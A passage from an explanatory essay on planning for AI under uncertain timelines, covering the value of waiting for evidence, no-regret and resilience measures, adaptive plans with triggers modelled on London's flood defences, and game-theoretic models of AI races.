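| Share of value that delay destroys | Value of waiting if the evidence arrives | Chance of evidence needed for waiting to be better |
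|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | Any |
| 10% | 31 | More than 32% |
| 20% | 22 | More than 45% |
| 30% | 13 | More than 77% |
| One third | 10 | Waiting is never better |

The evidence does not have to be perfect for waiting to be worthwhile. If delay causes no loss, waiting for a signal that is right 80% of the time is still worth 26.

The option might also close before the government acts. If delay has no other downside, waiting remains the better choice in this example until there is a 75% chance that the government would be too late in the future where the programme is worth 180. The tolerable risk is much smaller when the stakes are higher. If the good case is worth 1,000 instead of 180, committing now is worth 420 and waiting 450. Waiting still gains only 30, the average loss it avoids, and a 7% chance of being too late is enough to cancel that gain. People who think that a programme might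 prevent human extinction can therefore accept this arithmetic and still refuse to wait. A rival who may move first also changes the value of waiting, since a government that delays can fall behind.

### Evidence that may come too late

Ord accepts that waiting for uncertainty to resolve sometimes works, but thinks it will fail for AI timelines. The uncertainty will probably last until the events themselves arrive, when governments will have time for only the most "knee-jerk responses". In the example, the government would discover that the programme is worth 180 only when it can no longer start it. Waiting is then worth nothing, and even a gamble with an average return of 10 is better. This is an extreme case of the Collingridge dilemma, in which the knowledge needed to control a technology comes too late to use.

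Sarma and colleagues also warn that the uncertainty may not resolve before major decisions have to be made. They add that if the forecasters who expect AGI within one to four years are right, much of the preparation that governments have in mind could come too late, and they consider this a reason to hurry.

Events in autumn 2026 give some support to both sides. METR's report on Anthropic and the advances in mathematics changed several forecasts within weeks, so waiting did bring information. Yet in late November Kokotajlo and Erdil still disagreed widely about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. Evidence that AI was already speeding up its own development had the most influence on many forecasters, but that evidence comes late for anyone hoping to prepare beforehand.

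Ord's objection is strongest when a planner needs to know when transformative AI will arrive, but many decisions don't depend on that date. A government can find out whether criminals are using AI to write malicious software, or whether a safeguard works, without knowing it. Sarma and colleagues think that policies for workers can respond to job losses and productivity changes as they appear in the economy, whereas security measures should follow what AI systems can do. Waiting makes most sense when damage builds up gradually and visibly, and least sense when the danger is sudden and may first appear inside a company.

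Ord also criticizes officials who treat uncertainty as permission to believe whatever suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it will not, because the experts also consider that outcome credible. The comparison fits Trump's remark about "things that won't happen", but Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something closer to putting off an expensive new sea wall while stocking the emergency shelters.

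His essay even contains an argument for short commitments. He points out that there were no large language models nine years ago, and that by 2035 different companies may lead the field and different people will govern. He therefore advises planners who take later dates seriously to be less enthusiastic about measures tailored to today's world. A ten-year rule written around the current leading companies would be one such measure.

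### Clark's dilemma

In March 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in issue 405 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that powerful AI would probably arrive during the current presidential term, and perhaps as early as the end of 2026 (Clark, 2025). But he worried about recommending policies that would be worthwhile only if he was right about the date.

Until then he had recommended measures that he thought useful in any case:

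- an independent industry for measuring and testing AI models
- better government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy
- investment in chip manufacturing and electricity generation
- stronger security at the leading AI companies.

Clark calls these "no regret" actions. *Regret* is how much worse a plan does than the best plan for the future that occurs. In the worked example, a government that commits 100 and ends up in the bad case has a regret of 60. If the programme cost less than 40, it would pay for itself in both futures, so evidence about the date could not change the decision, and the government would have no reason to wait for it.

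Clark thought these measures would "almost certainly not" be enough if powerful AI did come by 2027, but stronger measures would be damaging mistakes if it came later. Extreme security would make life miserable for a company's staff and slow their research, and the company might eventually react by abandoning it. Compulsory testing by outsiders before a model's release would add delay and could provoke a political backlash. Clark saw a preview of this in the 2024 fight over California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Dramatic public demonstrations of misuse could persuade officials to act, but they might also give criminals ideas, and officials would be less likely to listen next time if the danger failed to appear.

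Clark offered no solution beyond a franker public discussion of the trade-offs. Eighteen months later, his chief executive was asking the whole industry to slow down, and the earliest of Clark's dates was only months away. An outside testing industry takes time to build, so hesitation in 2025 reduced what a government could require in 2026. But companies that commit early may later find the commitment unworkable, a problem Anthropic has since faced with its safety policy.

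Clark's list is also "no regret" only in the sense that it doesn't depend on when powerful AI arrives. More chips and electricity may be useful whether it arrives in 2030 or 2040, but MIRI's researchers would regret speeding up superintelligence in either case.

### Preparing without a date

Narayanan and Kapoor respond to Ord that much useful preparation does not require a forecast. They call this preparation *resilience*, a term they take from the scholars Marchant and Stevens, who define it as a system's capacity to deal with harm. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they contrast it with "the false comfort of prediction". A hospital that can restore its computers after an attack is better off whether the attacker is a teenager in 2027 or an AI agent in 2040. Companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA can obstruct bioterrorists even if they have never used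 AI.

Their original essay sorts resilience measures into four groups, and they expect three to help whatever AI turns out to be. One group protects institutions such as the free press. Another builds the capacity to respond, for instance by hiring technical experts into government. The third includes early-warning systems, mandatory reporting of serious incidents and defences against known risks. The remaining group, which includes the release of open models, helps if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

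The best evidence for this approach comes from cybersecurity. On the early internet, worms spread between computers and did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds took down leading websites. Defenders responded with safer browsers and operating systems, faster fixes and rewards for people who reported flaws. They also adopted automated tools that find flaws on a scale no human can match, although attackers could use the same tools. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

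Timelines still matter when planning for resilience, because governments need years to strengthen thousands of hospitals and small agencies. If advanced AI arrived early, much of that work would be unfinished. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to change, so slow adoption of AI would not provide the missing time. Recovery also requires that enough of society survives a shock to rebuild. That is a reasonable assumption for most cyberattacks, but MIRI's researchers reject it for superintelligence. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restricting access is fragile too, since one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it.

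Governments have done little of this work, though most of it could start without agreement on how dangerous AI is. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the way American government works. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, any of which can delay it, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. In May 2026, they had yet to see concrete federal action even on auditing or legal protection for safety researchers, which both camps support. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) still called resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. It also announced a research organisation to study, among other things, how fast AI is spreading and whether AI can improve itself. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that if governments keep neglecting resilience, a crisis will force them into the sweeping restrictions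 that waiting was supposed to avoid.

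## The case for plans that change as evidence arrives

People who want to prepare for an early arrival of advanced AI and people who would rather wait for evidence recommend some of the same groundwork, such as hiring technical experts into government and improving the monitoring of AI. They disagree about how much more to do. With an *adaptive plan*, a government or company can begin before that disagreement is settled. It takes limited steps first and states in advance what evidence will change the plan, usually by naming *triggers*, which are observable events that start a review or an agreed action. For example, a government could hire AI inspectors now and agree to consider licensing AI models once a model can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided.

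Analysts developed the main methods for writing such plans while working on water management and climate change, where the important dates are also unknown. Planners may have much less time to react to AI than to rising seas.

### Choosing a plan without choosing a forecast

In 1893, the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to predict American life in the 1990s. One foresaw that most businesses would communicate by electric transmission. Another thought that three hours would be a long day's work. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) points out that some of the commentators forecast reasonably well, but nobody in 1893 could have known which ones would. The book proposes *robust decision making*, a method for finding plans that work tolerably well across many possible futures.

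Analysts who use the method begin by listing the available actions, the uncertainties outside anyone's control, and how actions might lead to outcomes. They also list the standards by which different people would judge the results, because people who agree about the facts may still want different things. A computer then pairs each plan with each plausible future, which can produce hundreds to millions of cases. The analysts search these cases for futures in which a promising plan fails, revise the plan, and search again.

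Lempert and colleagues score each plan by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best available plan in the same future. A robust plan has small regret across a wide range of futures and by many people's standards, though it may not be the best plan in any of them. When they tested strategies for sustainable development in the 21st century, no fixed strategy was robust, whether it continued the existing course, sped up slightly or made a crash effort. They had more success with a strategy that included a "safety valve". Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) explain in *Shaping the Future* that in climate policy, such a valve ensures that emissions fall without letting the cost rise too far.

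In an invented example, a government can build all its AI safeguards now, wait, or follow an adaptive plan, building some now and the rest when a trigger occurs. The figures are losses, which include both the cost of preparing and the harm the government fails to prevent.

| Plan | AI arrives soon | In the middle | Late | Largest regret | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything now | 30 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 33.5 |
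| Wait | 100 | 40 | 20 | 70 | 51 |
| Adaptive plan | 45 | 30 | 25 | 15 | 32.75 |

The smallest losses in the three futures are 30, 30 and 20, and a plan's regret is how far its loss exceeds the smallest loss in that future. A government that builds everything now has a regret of 20 if AI arrives late, because it paid for safeguards that are out of date by then. A government that waits has a regret of 70 if AI arrives soon. The adaptive plan's largest regret is 15, which also occurs if AI arrives soon, because the government has to rush to finish its safeguards.

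Choosing the plan with the smallest worst-case regret requires no probabilities, which is useful when experts cannot agree on any. The statistician Leonard Savage, who described this rule in the mid-20th century, also recognised its faults. It can give too much weight to very unlikely disasters. In a group, it gives an opinion the same weight whether one person holds it or a hundred do, and participants can manipulate the result by lying about which futures they take seriously. Lempert and colleagues try to limit these problems by examining many futures and reporting those in which the chosen plan does badly.

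The last column assumes a 30% chance that AI arrives soon, 35% in the middle and 35% late. The adaptive plan's expected loss is then only 0.75 lower than that of building everything now. The adaptive plan loses 15 more if AI arrives soon and 15 less if it arrives late, so it has the lower expected loss only when a late arrival is more likely than an early one. If "soon" means the current US presidential term and "late" means after the next two terms, Kokotajlo's distribution puts the chances at 28% and 24%, and building everything now has the lower expected loss, 32.4 against 33. Erdil, who expects full automation considerably later, would favour the adaptive plan. Neither forecaster would choose to wait. Even if an early arrival were impossible, waiting would beat the adaptive plan only if the chance of a late one were above two thirds.

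The least reliable figure in the table is the adaptive plan's loss of 45 if AI arrives soon, because it assumes that the government notices the trigger and responds in time. At the original probabilities, the plan no longer has the lowest expected loss if this figure exceeds 47.5. If it exceeds 50, the plan also no longer has the smallest maximum regret.

### Actions with sell-by dates

Planners also need to decide the order of their steps and when to move from one to the next. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) offers a method for this and applies it to water management in the Dutch part of the Rhine delta.

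Planners start by defining success. In the Dutch example, success means no floods for 100 years, water shortages about once in ten years at most, and no damage to nature. Planners then look for futures in which current policy would fall short of those goals. By 2100, the sea in the delta might rise by 35 to 85 centimetres, and the Dutch population might fall from 16 million to 12 million or grow to 24 million.

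Next they list possible actions and work out each one's *tipping point*, the conditions under which it no longer achieves the goal. The date when those conditions arrive is the action's *sell-by date*. For instance, engineers may know that a dike is high enough until the sea rises by half a metre, but not whether that will happen in 2070 or 2110. The method can work with a rough estimate, such as that an action will last about 50 years, and at any rate between 40 and 60. Haasnoot and colleagues thought that the existing Dutch policy would probably last about 30 years and that improvements could add another ten.

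The planners then join actions into pathways, in which a new action takes over when the previous one stops working. They draw the pathways like a metro map, with stations where they can switch from one action to another. In one illustrative map, current policy fails after four years. Switching to action B works for only about five more. Action C works for the rest of the century in all but one scenario, while A and D do so in every scenario. A planner might still choose C if it were cheaper, knowing that a later switch could be necessary.

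The planners use this map to select a few preferred pathways and prepare for things that could go wrong. They choose measurements to watch, called *signposts*, and the values that will trigger a response. They then separate actions to take now from those that can wait, and identify steps worth taking now only because they keep a later option open. Marsh's proposed register of AI chips is partly such a step, because it would make a later agreement with China easier to verify.

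### London's flood defences

London already uses a flood plan that can change as evidence arrives. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), flood defences along the Thames protect 1.42 million people and property worth more than £321 billion. The best known is the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates that by 2021 was almost 40 years old and had closed nearly 200 times. It will eventually need to be upgraded or replaced, but the date depends partly on how fast the sea rises.

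The Environment Agency measures changes in the estuary every five years and updates the plan every ten. Its *Taking an adaptive approach* lists what staff track, including the condition of the defences, the number of people and homes, wildlife habitat and projections of sea-level rise. Until 2035 the agency and its partners will mainly maintain the existing defences and plan the next ones. They will upgrade many of them between 2035 and 2050, and the barrier's successor should be working by 2070.

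The first full review changed several dates, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The agency now wants to upgrade the defences upstream of the barrier by 2050 instead of 2065. Downstream, the deadline is still 2040, but the agency now allows 10 to 15 years for planning instead of 5. It also moved the decision on the barrier from 2050 to 2040 to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction. These changes show that planners can misjudge both when they will need a response and how long it will take.

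The review also made the plan more flexible. The agency had originally favoured two options, upgrading the existing barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. It found that the options now differed less in their costs and benefits, so it kept them all open, including flood storage and a barrier further downstream, and promised to reassess them by 2030. Some corrections were reassuring. For example, the agency halved its estimate of tidal habitat loss in the estuary by 2105, from 1,200 hectares to 598.

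The dates may have to move again. RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* article, reports that climate change will force Britain to build a new barrier 20 years earlier than planned. If the original date was 2070, the new barrier must be working by 2050. A decision in 2040 would then leave ten years for a project for which the agency had allowed thirty. Regular reviews can reveal this problem early enough to bring the decision forward, but they cannot make the barrier quicker to build.

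### What to start now and what to tie to a trigger

Sarma and colleagues apply a similar approach to AI by asking how much each policy depends on when advanced AI arrives. Some investments are useful whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050, or through a technology quite different from today's. For governments, these include technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking their progress and forums for international coordination. Other policies make sense only on certain timelines, such as strict near-term safety requirements if advanced AI arrives early, or leaving the labour market to adjust if it arrives later. Officials who adopt such policies should say which timeline they are assuming and when they will review that assumption.

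Different policies also need different evidence. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three areas:

| Policy area | Evidence that should change policy | What a government needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Security | AI shows a dangerous ability, even before release | Access to unreleased models and staff who can test them |
| Research and competitiveness | None; support should continue on any timeline | Steady funding for research, training and infrastructure |
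| Jobs | Observed changes in employment, wages and productivity | Money and systems for unemployment insurance, retraining and portable benefits |

The areas overlap, since one new capability can create a security problem and also change which research deserves funding. The right-hand column matters most for planning. A government can wait for evidence of job losses before it pays larger benefits, but the legislation and administrative work needed to pay them take years. If AI took over a large share of office work at once, retraining might not help much, because comparable new jobs might not appear in time.

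Sarma and colleagues also suggest reconsidering the timeline itself if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Planners who had assumed a late arrival would then have to revise that assumption.

Governments can test a plan before any trigger occurs. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) provides five scenarios for this purpose, without estimating how likely each one is. They differ in how capable AI is, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people use it, how many workers it displaces, and how far countries cooperate.

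In "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", progress slows and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks, though it still causes serious disruption in "Open Frontier". In "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", progress continues and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. Workers find new roles in "Augmented Growth", but in "Transformation Economy" AI displaces many of them and most of the profits go abroad. In "Take-Off", AI surpasses experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, and companies neglect safety as they race one another.

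An official could use these scenarios to test a plan that relies on retraining displaced workers. The plan would probably do well in "Augmented Growth", which has many new jobs to retrain for, and badly in "Transformation Economy". The official could then add income support and decide in advance to expand it if an early sign of "Transformation Economy" appears, such as a rise in long-term unemployment among office workers.

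The exercise's five scenarios cannot cover the range of futures that Lempert and colleagues explore by computer, and their method is most likely to mislead when analysts leave out an important future. All five scenarios stop at 2030, so they are of little use for judging a plan that must last until 2045. They also exclude any British government action by design, so they are useful for testing policies but are not themselves an adaptive plan. The office describes the document as "not a statement of policy".

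### Dividing effort between early and late arrival

A plan can also hedge by supporting both work that produces results quickly and work that takes years. In his essay for Forethought, Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society give an early arrival of advanced AI more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then. He thinks specialists in AI safety and governance already do this. They may have gone further and begun to bet on an early arrival, neglecting work that would help if it came later.

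His example is a book, which he expects to take about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. If the book is worthless in that case and keeps its full value V otherwise, its expected value is

(1 − 0.2) × V = 0.8V.

A quicker project is therefore better only if it is worth more than 80% of what the book would be worth if it were certain to arrive in time. Ord observes that a person's best option is often several times better than the next best, so losing 20% of its value may not change the choice. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should still choose it about half the time.

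The result depends on Ord's timeline. With Kokotajlo's median of 2030, a book begun in 2026 would retain less than half its value. Work done now is also more neglected, and Ord accepts that this sometimes matters more than the chance of being late.

Long projects can compensate by growing. In 2009, Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. It has since attracted more than 10,000 members, and Ord estimates that it has done thousands of times as much good as he could have done alone. Most new organisations will not do nearly as well, but this example shows why a funder might support a few slow projects even if most of the money goes to fast ones.

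One person can rarely work on both kinds of project at once, so Ord's advice applies mainly to the whole community and its funders. A funder can also change the division over time, for instance by moving new grants towards faster projects when forecasts of AI timelines shorten. Grants already spent on a half-finished doctorate or book are harder to redirect.

### How much warning an adaptive plan needs

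An adaptive plan works only if its response is ready in time. Within the warning time, the planner has to notice the sign, decide what to do and build the response. Lead time covers only the last of these stages. The plan therefore succeeds if

warning time > time to notice + time to decide + lead time.

Suppose that a government has 18 months' warning before it needs a new safeguard:

| Stage | Unprepared government | Prepared government |
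|---|---|---|
| Notice the sign | 12 months, with annual assessments | 3 months, with quarterly assessments |
| Decide | 12 months | 2 months, with options agreed in advance |
| Build the response | 24 months | 6 months, with staff and equipment in place |
| Total | 48 months | 11 months |

These figures are invented, but they show why better monitoring is not enough. Even if the unprepared government noticed the sign immediately, it would still need 36 months to respond. Building part of the response beforehand saves it the most time.

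The adaptive plan's loss of 45 in the earlier table assumes that this condition holds. If the condition fails and the government suffers the same loss of 100 as if it had waited, a failure rate of about 1 in 22 removes the plan's advantage in expected loss over building everything now. If measures already in place limit the loss to 70, that threshold rises to 1 in 10. Keeping failures below either rate is hard for a government that depends on AI companies to tell it what their newest models can do.

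The actual delays are discouraging. METR published its measurement of Anthropic's Mythos preview ten weeks after the company began using the model internally. The Government Office for Science developed its previous set of AI scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025. Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare and that the transition to superintelligence would also take one to two years, so a government that starts building the technology when the transition begins will probably finish too late.

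Planners can gain time by acting on earlier signs, though these produce more false alarms. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several indicators continuously, an approach closer to quantitative finance than to traditional technology forecasting. They consider the automation of AI research the most relevant indicator of a sudden acceleration. AI companies can measure it best, but each may hesitate to publish its figures if competitors do not.

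London's flood planners have an easier task than AI planners because the sea rises over decades and the agency can measure it without a company's permission. A review every five years is enough for a barrier that takes thirty years to plan and build, but governments that review AI policy every five years could miss the entire period in which they might act.

### Whether governments act on triggers

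Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as automatic "trip wires". AI systems have already passed professional examinations, mastered tests whose designers expected them to remain difficult for years, and gained users extremely quickly. None of these milestones alone led to a dramatic change in policy. The right response to a milestone depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee, so Sarma and colleagues would use indicators to organise regular assessments and give officials a shared vocabulary.

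The milestones show that impressive progress alone does not make governments act. They are weaker evidence about triggers, because no government had promised a particular response if AI passed a law exam. AI companies' if-then commitments, which are safety policies that link specific AI abilities to promised safeguards, provide a more direct test.

People may also dispute whether a trigger has occurred. Suppose a government had agreed to act once AI could complete a software task that takes a person eight hours. According to the Government Office for Science, leading models could complete 12-hour tasks in February 2026 with a success rate of about 50%. At an 80% success rate, METR's best result in April was 1.5 hours. The government would have had to act if it used the 50% rate, but not if it used the 80% rate. A trigger based on AI automating half of AI research would be even harder to judge.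 METR attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI's help, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the research AI does.

Planners can avoid some of these disputes by specifying the test, the success rate and who will judge the result. They cannot specify everything, especially for abilities that nobody yet knows how to measure. If AI companies know a trigger in advance, they may also be tempted to keep a model's score just below it.

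*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) nevertheless recommends automatic triggers for public bodies that use AI. If a specified capability or pattern of incidents appeared, the body would immediately restrict access, order an independent review or suspend the system. It would also review its rules every three or six months. Xavier has not tested the framework, but it has a clear advantage when there is little warning, because officials have already decided what to do. The reviews that Sarma and colleagues prefer take time, and governments may have the least time when the danger is greatest.

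Some measures can take effect automatically when a trigger is met, while others should go through a review first. A public body can suspend an AI system for a month and restore it if the alarm was false, so an automatic suspension risks little. A law that permanently restricts who may train AI models is much harder to undo, so its trigger should only start a review. A government could also combine the two approaches by imposing a temporary limit automatically and letting it expire unless a review supports it.

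A government could also announce that it is monitoring AI, call that an adaptive plan, and postpone every difficult decision. In the invented table, its loss if AI arrived soon would be 100, the same as if it had openly chosen to wait. The Trump administration has named no evidence that would change its policy, so the policy is closer to waiting than to an adaptive plan.

London's planners protect themselves from this by setting deadlines as well as triggers. They must reassess the options for the barrier by 2030 and choose one by 2040, even if no measurement has caused alarm. Legislators can similarly add a clause to a law that requires them to review it by a fixed date. An adaptive plan for AI would also need a budget for work that must start immediately, such as hiring evaluators or setting up a benefits system, because a trigger is of little use to a government that cannot respond.

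Even a well-designed plan is hard to prove better than its rivals. Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge that following one plan cannot show that the method behind it works unless a competing plan runs in parallel. Their Dutch example was a simplified illustration. London has revised its plan in response to evidence, which many governments fail to do, but it has yet to make the expensive decision about the barrier. Institutions that governments built for earlier technologies have longer records, and some of these include decisions made under pressure.

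## Does not knowing the date make rivals race?

A government can wait for evidence, or for the trigger in an adaptive plan, only if it is free to choose its own pace, and a rival can take that freedom away. But not knowing when transformative AI will arrive doesn't by itself force every company and country to hurry in case it comes soon. Uncertainty about the date is separate from uncertainty about how far ahead rivals are and about how much winning is worth. Two companies could both be certain that AI will surpass human experts in 2030 and still race to get there first. If the runner-up would do almost as well as the winner, they could feel little pressure even with no idea of the date.

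### Adding a rival to the waiting calculation

In the earlier example, a government gained 10 on average by committing to a programme at once and 40 by waiting to learn whether the programme was worthwhile. Suppose that while it waits, a rival may take the prize with probability *q*, leaving the government with nothing. Waiting is then worth

40 × (1 − q).

As with any other risk of being too late, committing at once is better only if q exceeds 75%.

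The threshold falls quickly if losing also harms the government. If the rival's victory does the government L in damage when the programme turns out to be worthwhile, waiting is worth 40 × (1 − q) − ½ × q × L.

| Damage if the rival wins (L) | Chance of losing above which the government should commit now |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 80 | 38% |
| 520 | 10% |
| 1,120 | 5% |

The date is the same in every row, and only the stakes differ. People who think the loser of an AI race would lose its independence are assuming stakes similar to those in the bottom row. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that such reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

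Uncertainty about the date can raise or lower q, so it adds pressure to race when the rival seems slow and reduces it when the rival seems close. Suppose the government needs a year to gather its evidence. If it knows that its rival needs two years, q is zero and it can safely wait. If the rival is equally likely to need six months or three and a half years, the average is still two years, but q is now 50%. If losing would do damage of 80, waiting has become worthless and the government should commit. But if the government had been sure that its rival was six months away, the same uncertainty would lower q from 100% to 50%. If losing did no damage, waiting would then become the better choice again.

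Economists use the term *pre-emption* for moving early to forestall a rival. They study it together with the value of waiting in models called *option games*, which Tan (2025) reviews in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In the pre-emption models of the 1980s, including one by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole, firms move earlier and earlier until going first is worth no more than going second. Helen Weeds found in 2002 that if a technology is uncertain enough, both firms may hold back for a time before they race. But these models usually assume that a firm can lose no more than it invested, which poorly describes a race that might end in catastrophe.

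### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is about uncertainty over who is ahead. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by cutting safety. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

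Unlike a single developer, teams also care who wins. *Enmity* (*e*) is 0 if a team is just as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/n. The gain and the cost balance when

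s = μ ÷ (e × n),

up to a maximum of 1. More teams or more enmity mean less safety. A larger μ means more safety, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

If teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones take more risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its margin over the second team, and a close race is dangerous. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

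| Teams | μ | Enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Making capabilities public is sometimes safer than letting each team know only its own, as in the third row, where enmity is lower.

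The model doesn't represent time. Teams choose their safety level once, and then the race ends. Armstrong and colleagues come closest to considering an unknown date when they compare the case of complete ignorance to real AI research, in which teams know their resources but not how hard AI is to build. This comparison suggests that ignorance makes teams more careful, but it is loose because the difficulty of building AI affects every team. If that difficulty lowered every team's capability by the same unknown amount, AI would arrive later but the same team would win.

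### Models in which rivals can respond

In a more recent paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to a full race. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

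If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and they can profitably pace themselves without a government telling them to. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and pacing are stable, so each firm's behaviour depends on what it expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety and more patient firms both favour pacing.

Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide new capabilities until they deploy them. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts, and the harder pacing is to sustain. In the 2013 model, a team could use information only to judge how desperate to be, whereas here a firm can also use it to detect that a rival has stopped pacing. The newer model better fits AI companies that watch one another for years, and the older one better fits a final sprint. Such delays do occur, as when Anthropic used its Mythos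 preview internally for six weeks before releasing it.

Tan is more pessimistic about whether fear of a disaster can restrain anyone. Two countries can each deploy a powerful AI worth V at a cost of I. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs each country D. If the country that comes second gets a share S of the prize, the payoffs are

- going first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
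- going second: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. With S = 0, π = 50% and I = 10, each country prefers to go first whenever V exceeds 20, whether a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 or 1,000. But deploying the AI has a positive expected value only if V exceeds 120 in the first case or 1,020 in the second. Tan calls the range between 20 and that higher threshold the "suicide region", because each country deploys there despite expecting a loss.

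A country has more reason to race if it believes its own AI is safer than its rival's. If D is 100 and a country thinks its AI has a 50% chance of being safe but its rival's has only a 45% chance, it prefers to go first once V exceeds 10. Such a country will hurry more the more it fears a catastrophe.

The cancellation depends on assuming that if a country doesn't deploy, its rival will. If one country's restraint made the other more likely to hold back, the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found stable cooperation in a game that begins before the race does, provided the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race, so it may not be in that country's interest.

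In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development. Gan estimates that three competing companies would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule limiting the computing power they spend on research, they would take 69 months.

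The companies move faster than the common pace because each wants to win the market and each bears only part of the risk that its speed creates. The incentive to win the market accounts for about 65% of the extra catastrophe risk from racing if full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% if that chance is 25%. Both figures average over the order in which Gan removes the two incentives.

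These figures come from a model, not from measurements of how real companies behave. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, then made competition in the model strong enough to produce that level of spending. The model is more useful for comparing policies. If every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to only 54%, compared with 4% under the common rule. One company slowing down alone would also achieve much less than the common rule. Gan expects that the voluntary White House accord of 29 September will not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

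In these models, not knowing the date never causes companies or countries to race. Gan fixes the length of the race in advance. Tan lets the value of AI change unpredictably, but compares the payoffs only at the moment of deployment, so the unpredictability does not affect the decision. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) varies what it calls technological uncertainty, meaning how far luck can overturn a lead. If one of two evenly matched countries races while the other pauses, the model's formula gives the racer an 82% chance of winning when this uncertainty is 0.1, but only 54% when it is 1. More uncertainty of this kind therefore weakens the incentive to race.

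Evidence about how people behave in such races is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Their unsafe choices depended more on the state of the competition than on the level of risk or their own attitudes to risk. This supports the focus on relative position, although people in an experiment have much less at stake than a company or government.

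### Forecasts that change the race

Forecasts can affect a race even if uncertainty does not cause it. Sarma and colleagues point out that an optimistic forecast of AI progress attracts money and talent and gives officials a sense of urgency, which may make the predicted event happen sooner. A pessimistic forecast may discourage investment or make people complacent.

Sarma and colleagues' main example is Moore's Law, which began as an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving. The semiconductor industry then built its technology roadmaps around it, and each company knew it would fall behind if it missed the expected pace. Gordon Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The shared forecast helped companies, investors and governments coordinate their plans. Sarma and colleagues think shared AI timelines could do the same for safety research, but warn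 that forecasters and AI companies belong to the same social networks and may make the same mistakes.

In the waiting calculation, a forecast of early AI raises q for everyone who believes it. Each government also knows that its rival has read the forecast, and may expect the rival to speed up. A wrong forecast can have the same effect, as when the United States feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, though it was not.

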